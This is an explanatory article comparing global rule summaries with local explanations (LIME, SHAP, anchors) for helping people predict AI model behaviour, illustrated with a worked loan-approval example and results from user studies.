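# Global Model Summaries and Local Explanations: Which Helps People Predict What an AI Will Do

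## The two kinds of explanation and how a user's expectations are tested

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who build and use them. Much of it concerns systems that nobody can understand by inspecting them, such as neural networks, which combine thousands of numbers or more to produce a single answer. A person who works with such a system, here called the model, still needs to know roughly what to expect from it. For example, a bank clerk who receives a recommendation to refuse a loan needs some idea of when the model makes such recommendations and when to overrule them.

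Those expectations depend on a mental model, the user's internal picture of how the AI system behaves. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, say that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour and a very good one lets the person predict it. More recent work sometimes has a different emphasis. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the term as a user's understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries.

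Designers can try to help users build a mental model of an AI in two ways. A global summary describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs. A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output for one input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave the local example of someone who wants to know why a bank rejected a particular loan application. They suggested that global knowledge may matter more to someone who is doing science or looking for bias. Which kind better helps an ordinary user predict the model's behaviour is a separate question.

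### One loan model, explained twice

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, and a model approves or refuses each of them based on three features: yearly income, the share of income that already goes to debt payments, and years in the current job. The model is a large collection of decision trees that vote, and no one at the bank can read it. An analyst studies its decisions and writes a global summary in three rules.

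| Rule | Applicants it applies to | Applicants on whom the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 40% of income: refuse | 300 | 285 |
| Debt payments of 40% or less, income of $40,000 or more: approve | 450 | 430 |
| Debt payments of 40% or less, income below $40,000, under two years in the job: refuse | 150 | 140 |
| No rule applies | 100 | – |

Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule or explanation applies at all, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the explanation implies the same output as the model gives. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's decision on applicant *x* and *g*(*x*) for the decision the rules imply. Over the 900 covered applicants, the standard formula, which *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) sets out for classification, gives

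$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right] = \frac{855}{900} = 95\%,$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they differ. An analyst who counted the 100 uncovered applicants as misses would report 85.5% for the same three rules, so a fidelity figure means little without the coverage beside it. Nor does fidelity have anything to do with who repays. As *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) makes explicit, the comparison is with the black box and not with the original data. Rules can match a terrible model perfectly.

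Maria, a refused applicant, earns $52,000, spends 45% of it on debt payments and has been in her job for a year. The model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100 and approves those who score 50 or above. The average score is 50, and Maria's is 20. A feature attribution, the most common form of local explanation, divides this 30-point difference among her three features: −35 for her debts, +10 for her income and −5 for her short time in the job. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for computing scores of this general kind, while a related method, anchors, gives a rule for the single case instead. Maria learns from the attribution that her debts led to the refusal, but not that the cutoff for debt payments is near 40% of income. The attribution scores also strictly apply only to her.

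The two formats may give different kinds of understanding, not just different amounts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that an explanation of a single prediction gives what philosophers call understanding-why, while a stand-in for the whole model gives an understanding of the model as an object, and that the two may involve different mental processes.

### What can serve as a global summary

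The analyst obtained the three rules by training a small, readable model to reproduce the complex model's decisions about applicants. A readable model trained to imitate a complex one is called a surrogate. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same method with a decision tree as the surrogate. The bank still makes its decisions with the complex model and uses the surrogate only to describe it.

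The bank could also discard the complex model, add a fourth rule for the 100 leftover applicants and use the rules to make its decisions. The summary would then be the model itself, so its fidelity would be 100% by construction. Any loss from the change would show up in bad loans. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, distinguish interpretable models from separate explainers in this way and note that a separate explainer's fidelity is uncertain. There are intermediate cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that agree with the model on a finite set of points from surrogates built to give the same output on every input in a domain. The bank's 95% fidelity applies to a finite set of applicants, so the figure could be different for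 next year's.

A global summary can also consist of examples. The bank could show its clerks a dozen past applicants and the model's decision on each, chosen to span the model's behaviour. For an agent that acts over time, such as a game-playing program, the equivalent is a policy summary, a small set of clips or situations that shows how the agent acts. A summary can also be a written account. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, use the term behaviour descriptions for details of how an AI performs on subgroups of cases. Unlike the three rules, a behaviour description of the loan model could cover its mistakes, for example "often refuses high earners with large debts who would have repaid."

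### The tests

The most common objective test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for an input they have not seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim define the task as predicting this output "regardless of the true output". For example, a clerk who has read the three rules considers an applicant who earns $38,000, spends 20% of it on debt, and has been in the job for one year. If the model refuses the applicant, the correct prediction is "refuse", even if the applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

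This test can go wrong in two ways. If the clerk sees feature scores for the applicant whose outcome they are predicting, the scores may reveal the decision. And if the model is right about 90% of applicants, someone who judges credit perfectly will predict its decisions 90% of the time without ever having seen it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, addressed both problems in a study of small neural networks that classified movie reviews and census records. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted again. The model was right on half the test items and wrong on the other half, so always choosing the correct answer would match its output only 50% of the time.

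A good score on a prediction test shows that a person can anticipate the model on inputs like the tested ones, but not how they do it or whether they would bother to do it at work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people predict a simulated AI's verdicts on the fat content of meals. One type of explanation showed similar plates of food, the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and people predicted 64% of verdicts correctly with either. Other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the example plates but only 48% with the ingredient lists, a difference the prediction test had not detected. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction test forces people to study explanations they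 would otherwise skim.

Counterfactual simulation starts from a case the person already knows and alters it. For example, the person might be asked whether the model would still refuse Maria if she paid off a loan and her debt payments fell from 45% to 35% of income. The second rule implies that it would approve her. Her feature scores suggest that she should reduce her debt, but they do not show how many of the 35 lost points she would regain. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people name the change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the change and asked for the output, because that is easier to run at scale, and researchers now use this version with language models too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor forecast a model's answer to an altered question twice, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original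 answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores only the altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so it in effect measures fidelity within coverage. Success shows that a person understands what matters near one case, but someone who predicts every variation of Maria's case correctly could still be unable to predict the decision for an applicant who is nothing like her.

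A third test is whether people catch the model's mistakes. Researchers may count how often a person rejects wrong advice, measure how far the person moves away from a bad estimate, or ask where the model goes wrong. This is the only one of the tests that detects over-reliance, which is following an AI's output when it is wrong. But a person may catch errors by knowing the subject, without understanding the model. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a readable model of bicycle rentals that they had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. With its help, the participants forecast rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 compared with its 121. Yet they correctly identified the regions where it erred on only about a third of the questions, compared with a sixth expected by chance.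 Kruschel and colleagues concede that their design cannot fully separate knowledge of the model from common sense about bicycles.

Finally, researchers can ask people to rate the explanation or their own understanding. Ratings are easy to collect and show whether users like an explanation, which affects whether they will look at it, but they are poor evidence that users can predict what the AI will do. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region that supposedly drove a simulated AI's choice between two classes. The group whose highlighting overlapped the true region by only 55% predicted 52.5% of the choices correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how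 the AI worked.

### Understanding the summary, predicting the model, knowing when it errs

Studies use "understanding" to mean several things. Mohseni and colleagues sort measures of a user's mental model into understanding of the model, prediction of its outputs and prediction of its failures, but many experiments measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a workshop proposal, argues that results are hard to compare because each method of measurement assumes something different about what a mental model is. When the explanation is a global summary, whether a person understands the summary is a separate question from whether they understand the model.

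A loan officer named Ben might know the summary's three rules by heart and apply them correctly. If the bank moves him to a town where most applicants earn under $40,000, owe little and have kept the same job for decades, none of the rules will apply to those applicants, and he won't be able to predict the model's decisions about them even though he understands the summary. Where the rules do apply, he will still get some predictions wrong because the rules don't match the model perfectly. A quiz on the rules would not reveal his difficulty, and a multiple-choice quiz might overstate his ability further. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) observes that people can recognise an answer they could not have produced, or just guess it.

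Real participants also sometimes describe an AI's behavior correctly without predicting it well, or predict it well without being able to describe it. Baer and colleagues gave one group slightly inaccurate highlighting, and 17 people in that group correctly described the pattern behind the AI's choices, but only 8 of those 17 predicted at least 80% of the choices. With fully accurate highlighting, 23 people reached 80%, and 11 of them named the wrong pattern or none. Some of this may be noise, because a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. Anderson and colleagues found a similar gap among 124 people watching a game-playing agent. Those who saw two kinds of explanation together described the agent better than those who saw none, but in some situations they predicted its next move worse than every other group.

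Ben's colleague Dana has handled so many files that she can predict the model's decisions almost perfectly. Suppose that 60 of the applicants with heavy debts earn over $100,000 and would have repaid, but the model refuses them all. Dana predicts each refusal but never recognizes it as a mistake. Anyone who knows both the model's yes-or-no decision and the right answer also knows whether the model is wrong, so Dana either doesn't know enough about borrowers or doesn't stop to use what she knows.

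*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that the habit matters. It reports experiments with 3,800 people and simple linear models of apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a two-feature model predicted its outputs better than anyone else. Participants were also shown an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Those who could see a model's workings corrected that price less than those who saw only a black box. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment, when the researchers added a note pointing out that such apartments were unusual. The people with the transparent model had probably focused too much on its coefficients to notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

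A person can also know when a model errs without knowing its rules or being able to predict its decisions. Ruth, who works in collections, has noticed that the model's decisions on seasonal workers keep turning out badly. Some of the workers it approves default, and some it refuses later borrow elsewhere and repay. Seasonal work is not one of the three features. Ruth has never seen the rules and could not say what the model will decide about the next fruit picker, but she knows to send the file for a second opinion.

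In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which players had to learn when an AI's advice was wrong. They define a model's error boundary as a function that labels each input "true" or "false" according to whether the model's output is correct. They warn against confusing this with the decision boundary, which determines the output itself. Players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also decline the advice and let the computer work out the answer, with no gain or loss. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could profit only by learning where Marvin failed. After several expensive mistakes, one player realised that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour, and played perfectly from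 then on.

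## The case for explaining one decision at a time

Supporters of local explanations argue that a complex model may have no description that is both short and true. A model made of hundreds of decision trees can treat debt differently for every combination of income and job history, and three rules cannot reproduce all of that. But the same model may behave simply for applicants similar to a given one, just as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method based on this idea. The paper argues that an explanation must at least match the model's behaviour near the case it explains, and notes that the features that matter there may not be the ones that matter overall.

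*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) offers some evidence for the premise. It presents an algorithm for one class of neural networks and tests it on heart disease data. For each patient, the algorithm finds a set of features that guarantees the network's prediction as long as their values stay fixed. The set contained 29% of the features on average when the others could vary only slightly, and more when they could take any value in the range of the data.

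The case for local explanations is also practical. A clerk handling Maria's application has to decide about Maria, and how the model treats fruit pickers hardly matters at that moment. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They illustrate the first kind of trust with a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether those are good reasons. Mohseni and colleagues report a common view that novices find local explanations less overwhelming than a description of the whole model.

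Even one explanation can reveal a problem that accuracy figures don't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the classifier's prediction for one post depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but 99% of the training posts that contained it were about atheism.

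### LIME fits a simple formula around one case

LIME needs no access to the model's workings. The analyst only has to be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. To explain Maria's refusal, the analyst first invents several thousand applicants by randomly changing her income, her debts and her time in the job, and has the bank's model score each of them. Then the analyst gives each invented applicant *z* a weight that depends on their distance *D* from Maria, *x*:

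$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An applicant half a width away from Maria gets a weight of 0.78, and one two widths away gets 0.02. Finally, the analyst fits a small linear formula to the model's scores, so that errors on close applicants count most. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the formula *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

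$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the model, and *z′* is the invented case in a form people can read. The first term measures how badly the formula reproduces the model near the case, and Ω penalizes complexity. In the original experiments, the penalty was a cap on the number of features in the formula. LIME uses the lasso, a standard selection method, to choose which features to keep, and then computes their weights by least squares. The invented cases are copies of the original with some words missing if it is a text, or some patches greyed out if it is an image.

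Suppose the formula for Maria takes off 4 points for every extra percentage point of income that goes to debt payments. Her score is 20, so she would reach the passing score of 50 if her debt payments fell from 45% of income to 37.5%. That is close to the real cutoff, so the clerk could use it to give her useful advice.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models that used at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features it should find. It found more than 90% of them. They concede that a linear formula will fail if the model is highly non-linear even near the case, and that some behaviour cannot be expressed in the explanation's terms. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the invented cases and showing users the result.

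### SHAP divides one output among the features

LIME's results depend on choices such as the width of the neighbourhood, and its designers made those choices by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead started from properties that the scores should have. The scores for a case should add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A feature that is missing from the input should score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score should not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of scores meets all these conditions. It consists of Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The score of feature *i* is

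$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the score to expect from the model for someone who knows only the features in *S*. The fractions have a simple meaning. They average the effect of revealing feature *i* over every order in which the features could come to light.

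Someone who knows nothing about Maria should expect the average score, 50. The analyst finds the expected score given only her income by keeping her income at $52,000, filling in the debts and job histories of other applicants, and averaging the model's outputs. Suppose the result is 66. The same procedure gives 20 for her debts alone, 44 for her time in the job alone, 24 for income and debts, 60 for income and time in the job, and 16 for debts and time in the job. All three together give her actual score of 20. The table shows how many points each feature adds or removes when the analyst reveals it.

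| Order of revealing | Income | Debts | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, job | +16 | −42 | −4 |
| Income, job, debts | +16 | −40 | −6 |
| Debts, income, job | +4 | −30 | −4 |
| Debts, job, income | +4 | −30 | −4 |
| Job, income, debts | +16 | −40 | −6 |
| Job, debts, income | +4 | −28 | −6 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +10 | −35 | −5 |

Every row adds up to −30, the gap between Maria's score and the average. But her income adds 16 points if the analyst reveals it before her debts and only 4 if the analyst reveals it afterwards, because this model gives people with heavy debts little credit for high earnings. The score of +10 averages the two. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a single number per feature hides such interactions, and propose separate scores for pairs of features.

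The calculation also treats the features as independent, so it may combine Maria's income with debts that nobody on that income has. The number of expected scores doubles with each added feature, from 8 for three features to more than a million for twenty, so software usually estimates the scores from samples. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for models made of trees, like the bank's.

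### Carrying an explanation to the next case

Supporters expect people to learn about the whole model as they see more explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues propose explaining several representative predictions for this purpose, and Mohseni and colleagues cite research suggesting that users can build a mental model from a collection of single cases.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that a large collection of local explanations can be more accurate than an ordinary global summary, because each explanation has to be faithful to only one case. They computed SHAP scores for a tree-based model that predicted deaths among 14,407 Americans. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Some measurements had little effect on average but a very large effect for a few people. A short global summary could easily omit both facts. However, Lundberg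 and colleagues saw these patterns by plotting thousands of explanations at once, while a clerk sees them one by one. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues observe in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) that explainable systems often leave users to work out the model's general behavior themselves.

The main objection is that an attribution does not show how similar another case must be for it to apply. Maria's LIME formula implies that an applicant like her with debt payments of 20% would score 120, on a scale that ends at 100. The formula has clearly stopped working by then, but a reader cannot tell from it where it stopped. Ribeiro and colleagues later raised this objection to their own method. For the sentence "This movie is not bad," LIME might show that "not" pushed the model towards a positive verdict. A reader who applied that lesson to a sentence containing "not good" would predict the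 wrong verdict.

SHAP scores are even harder to apply to other cases, because they are not slopes. Maria's +10 for income compares her income with all other applicants' incomes, some of them very far from hers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive SHAP score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not imply that changing the feature would have no effect. The bank's model could penalise applicants who earn slightly more than $52,000, and Maria's +10 would barely change. The paper also shows that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, SHAP scores alone cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how changing a feature would affect the output. It recommends querying the model directly, so a clerk who wants to know what would happen if Maria's debt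 payments fell to 35% can enter 35% and see the result.

### Anchors come with a stated scope

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) answered the objection by replacing the scores with a rule. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that the explained case meets. When those conditions hold, the model nearly always gives the same output, whatever the other features are. For "This movie is not bad," the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". If a new sentence lacks either word, the reader knows the anchor does not apply.

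Two numbers describe an anchor *A* for a case *x*. With *z* standing for a random comparable case, such as a past applicant, they are

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z)=f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ meets } A\bigr).$$

Precision is the rule's fidelity on the cases it covers. The analyst sets a minimum precision, 95% in the original experiments, and looks for the rule with the widest coverage that reaches it. Suppose the bank's model refuses 490 of the 1,000 applicants. The search for Maria's anchor could go like this:

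| Conditions | Applicants who meet them | Refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 490 | 49% | 100% |
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 300 | 285 | 95% | 30% |
| The same, and under two years in the job | 120 | 118 | 98% | 12% |
| The same, and income below $60,000 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 6% |

Each extra condition removes some of the exceptions, but also many applicants whom the shorter rule described correctly. If a bank requires 90% precision, the one-condition rule is enough. Raising the requirement to 99% takes three conditions, and clerks can then use the rule for only 6 applicants in 100.

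Real searches work similarly. The algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising candidates. It estimates their precision by querying the model on sampled cases, so the final precision holds with high probability, not certainty. A credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan" for a model of 400 trees trained on loans from the website Lending Club. For a borrower with a middling credit score, the anchor also needed a condition on loan size.

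Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME using simulated users and three datasets covering income, reoffending and loans. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. Simulated users who followed an anchor wherever its conditions held correctly predicted the model's output 93% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. Those who applied a LIME formula to every new case were right 66% to 81% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases.

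In another condition, the simulated user applied LIME only when its formula gave a confident answer. The researchers used the test results to choose a confidence cutoff at which LIME matched the precision of anchors. At that cutoff, LIME covered about twice as many cases as anchors on the income data and less than half as many on the loan data. LIME's formulas therefore did work for many other cases, but a real user could not have known which ones. A small study with students also favoured anchors.

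Anchors are least useful near the model's decision boundary. In the income data, the model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his race, age and occupation. Almost nobody else meets all nine. Ribeiro and colleagues say LIME may be better in such cases, though users could still overgeneralise from it. Coverage may also be lower when the model is complex. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors had fairly high coverage on single decision trees and random forests, but not on a more complex kind of tree model.

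Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, raise the more fundamental doubt that a local explanation may give the user no information about the model's other outputs. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that was still possible given the model's output for the explained case. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, SHAP scores rule out nothing. Such a tree could give any outputs for the next hundred applicants and still produce the same scores for Maria. Collecting more explanations does not help. Anchors with less than 100% precision are also uninformative, but a perfect anchor is informative because it fixes the output over a whole region. SHAP scores and imperfect anchors both become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

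This standard is very strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. A clerk who knows that the model refuses 285 of 300 applicants with heavy debts cannot be sure that it will refuse the next one. But the model probably will if the next applicant comes from the same population, and a probable answer is enough for forward simulation. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic inferences to future work. Their result is more damaging to SHAP, whose scores do not give the odds of any decision for the next applicant.

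Researchers can also work out the scope of an attribution after computing it. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) draw a box around the explained case, sample inputs inside it and check whether the explanation still matches the model well enough. They enlarge the box if it passes and shrink it if it fails. A clerk might then learn that Maria's formula holds for debt payments between 41% and 49% of income, within similar limits on the other two features. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) instead divide all possible inputs into regions where similar features matter and compute attributions for each region. Maria would get the scores for her region, and a clerk who had the scores for every region would have a kind of global summary.

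## The case for describing the whole model in rules

Clerks who get only local explanations have to work out the general pattern themselves. Supporters of rule summaries would rather state that pattern outright. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) argue in *Interpretable Decision Sets* that people should be able to see the boundaries between a model's decisions, not just what produced one of them. A clerk who knows the boundaries can predict a decision before the application arrives, and a manager can object to a rule before the bank applies it to anyone.

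A rule also has a stated scope, which a feature attribution lacks. If Maria asks why the model refused her, the clerk can point to the rule "debt payments above 40% of income: refuse". The clerk can also expect the model to refuse the other 299 applicants above that limit. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) therefore describes rule sets as a hybrid. The whole set is a global description, and the single rule that applies to a case can serve as a local explanation.

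### Decision lists and decision sets

How easily people can use rules depends partly on how the rules are arranged. A decision list is an ordered chain of if-then-else rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. As a list, the bank's summary would look like this:

1. If debt payments are above 40% of income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is $40,000 or more, approve.
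3. Otherwise, if time in the job is under two years, refuse.

These lines contain three conditions, although the same rules had six when the analyst first wrote them. The word "otherwise" replaces the other three. In full, the last line means that the model refuses an applicant if debt payments are not above 40% of income, income is not $40,000 or more, and time in the job is under two years. Read alone, the line suggests that the model refuses everyone who is new in a job. But for a nurse who started six months ago, earns $70,000 and spends 10% of it on debt, the correct reading of the list is "approve", because the line about income comes first. Every rule in a list implicitly includes the negation of all the earlier ones, so understanding the tenth rule means keeping nine others in mind.

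A decision set is an unordered collection of rules with those conditions written out, as in the analyst's original version:

- If debt payments are above 40% of income, refuse.
- If debt payments are 40% of income or less and income is $40,000 or more, approve.
- If debt payments are 40% of income or less, income is below $40,000 and time in the job is under two years, refuse.

This version is longer, but a clerk can read the rules in any order, or read only one, without getting the wrong idea.

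The hidden conditions can be hard to guess. Lakkaraju and colleagues show a decision list learned from medical records in which the third rule predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index exceeds a threshold. Because of the two rules above it, this rule applies only to patients who have no known risk of depression and do not both smoke and have a respiratory illness. The risk of depression matters only because of the rules' order. The problem is worst for outputs that appear late in a list, since the list defines them only as what the earlier rules leave over. Even a careful reader may be unable to work out the hidden conditions in a long list. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, note that finding a minimal set of features that guarantees a list's output is an NP-hard problem, so no known method is fast on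 every list.

One weakness of decision sets is that two rules can contradict each other. Suppose the analyst shortened the approval rule to "if income is $40,000 or more, approve". Maria, who has a high income and heavy debts, would then qualify for approval under one rule and refusal under another. Someone who read only one of the two rules could easily make the wrong prediction. Siala and colleagues show that people can work out rigorous explanations of a decision set's outputs by hand if its rules don't conflict, but they found conflicts in the sets that widely used rule-learning software produces, and also among anchors.

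A decision set used to make real decisions needs a way to choose between conflicting rules and a default output for cases that no rule covers. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the rule that performed best on the training data and used the most common output as the default.

### How an algorithm chooses the rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to select rules instead of writing them by hand. The algorithm first collects every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the cases and pairs each with every possible output, or class. It then searches these candidate rules for the set with the highest score. Their rules predicted real outcomes, such as a patient's disease, but an analyst can use the same method to build a surrogate by replacing the outcomes with a model's decisions. For the bank's three rules, the score would be based on the following quantities.

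| Aim | What the algorithm counts | Bank's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Few rules | Rules | 3 |
| Short rules | Conditions in all the rules together | 6 |
| Little overlap between rules with the same output | Applicants who meet both rules, added up over all pairs | 0 |
| Little overlap between rules with different outputs | Applicants who meet both rules, added up over all pairs | 0 |
| Every class covered | Classes with at least one rule | 2 of 2 |
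| Precision | Applicants for whom a rule gives the wrong output | 45 |
| Recall | Applicants for whom at least one rule gives the right output | 855 |

The score of a set of rules *R* is a weighted sum of seven terms, one for each row:

$$\text{score}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \lambda_i f_i(R)$$

Where a small count is better, the term is the largest value the count could take minus the count itself, so that no term is ever negative. For example, with *N* cases and |*S*| candidate combinations of conditions, the terms for the number of rules and for overlap between rules with different outputs are

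$$f_1(R) = |S| - |R|, \qquad f_4(R) = N\,|S|^2 - \sum \text{overlap}(r, r').$$

The aims can conflict. In the last rule of the bank's decision set, the analyst could delete the condition on debt payments, leaving five conditions instead of six, because the model nearly always refuses people with heavy debts anyway. But suppose 40 of the applicants with heavy debts also earn under $40,000 and are new in their jobs. They would now meet two refusal rules, and the overlap would rise from 0 to 40. The weights λ determine which version scores higher. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data to choose the weights, and took those that gave the best predictions with at most 15 rules and no more than 15% of cases uncovered.

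Two of the terms are based on the assumption that brevity helps readers, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people, most of them comparing a shorter rule with a longer one. People did not find the shorter rules more plausible, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred the longer ones. Longer rules can still be harder to use. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reported that extra lines in a set of rules made people slower to answer questions about it and less satisfied with it, but affected their accuracy much less. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) hypothesized that naming recurring combinations of conditions would save time, but the names also slowed people down.

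### Submodularity and the 2/5 guarantee

An algorithm cannot try every selection of rules. With just 100 candidates there are 2^100 selections, a number with 31 digits. But the score has a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns, that makes the search easier. A new rule never adds more to a large selection than it would add to a smaller selection contained in the large one. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, write this as

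$$f(B \cup \{u\}) - f(B) \;\le\; f(A \cup \{u\}) - f(A),$$

where *A* is the smaller selection, *B* the larger one, and *u* a rule that is in neither.

For example, suppose the rule "if debt payments are 40% of income or less and income is $100,000 or more, approve" covers 80 applicants, all of whom the model approves. If the summary is empty, adding the rule raises the number of correctly described applicants by 80. If the summary already contains the bank's three rules, adding it leaves that number unchanged, because the approval rule for incomes of $40,000 or more covers the same people. It also adds 80 to the overlap. The penalty for its length is the same either way. The presence of other rules can't make a rule more valuable under any of the seven terms.

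As the example shows, an extra rule can lower the score, so the algorithm must be able to remove rules as well as add them. Lakkaraju and colleagues use smooth local search, which starts with no rules. It estimates how much each candidate rule contributes by adding it to random selections of rules and removing it from them. It keeps rules that raise the score and drops rules that lower it until no such change remains. It then draws the final selection at random, with each rule's probability depending on whether it was kept. They run the algorithm with two settings and use the better result.

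The algorithm is guaranteed to score, on average, at least about 2/5 of the best possible score. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) credits this result to Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák, who also showed that no efficient method of this general kind can guarantee more than 1/2. Zhang and Gionis cite a randomised method that achieves 1/2.

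This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the total score, most of which can be constant. With 1,000 applicants and 100 candidate combinations of conditions, each of the two overlap terms starts at 1,000 × 100², or 10 million, before the summary contains any rules. The terms for classes and recall can add at most 1,002. If all the weights were equal, an empty summary would achieve more than 99.99% of the best possible score. Different weights would change these figures, but a fraction of the best possible score doesn't by itself show whether the rules are good.

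The rules that the algorithm found are better evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues ran it on the records of about 150,000 patients, each with one of six diseases. It produced 12 rules, which averaged about three conditions each and covered 87% of the patients. For comparison, the researchers used another method that favours few and short rules to learn a Bayesian decision list. That list had 11 rules, but none for two rare blood cancers.

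### Students read sets better than lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could understand these rules. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with if-then-else logic. Each student saw either the decision set or the Bayesian decision list and answered ten true-or-false questions. A typical question described a patient who smokes and has a respiratory illness, and asked whether this was enough to be certain that the patient had lung cancer. It is not enough if the only rule that could apply also requires the patient to be 50 or older. Each student also wrote two plain-language descriptions of the patients to whom the rules assign a particular disease. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and the researchers discarded about 11% of them because the evaluators disagreed.

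| | Decision set | Bayesian decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
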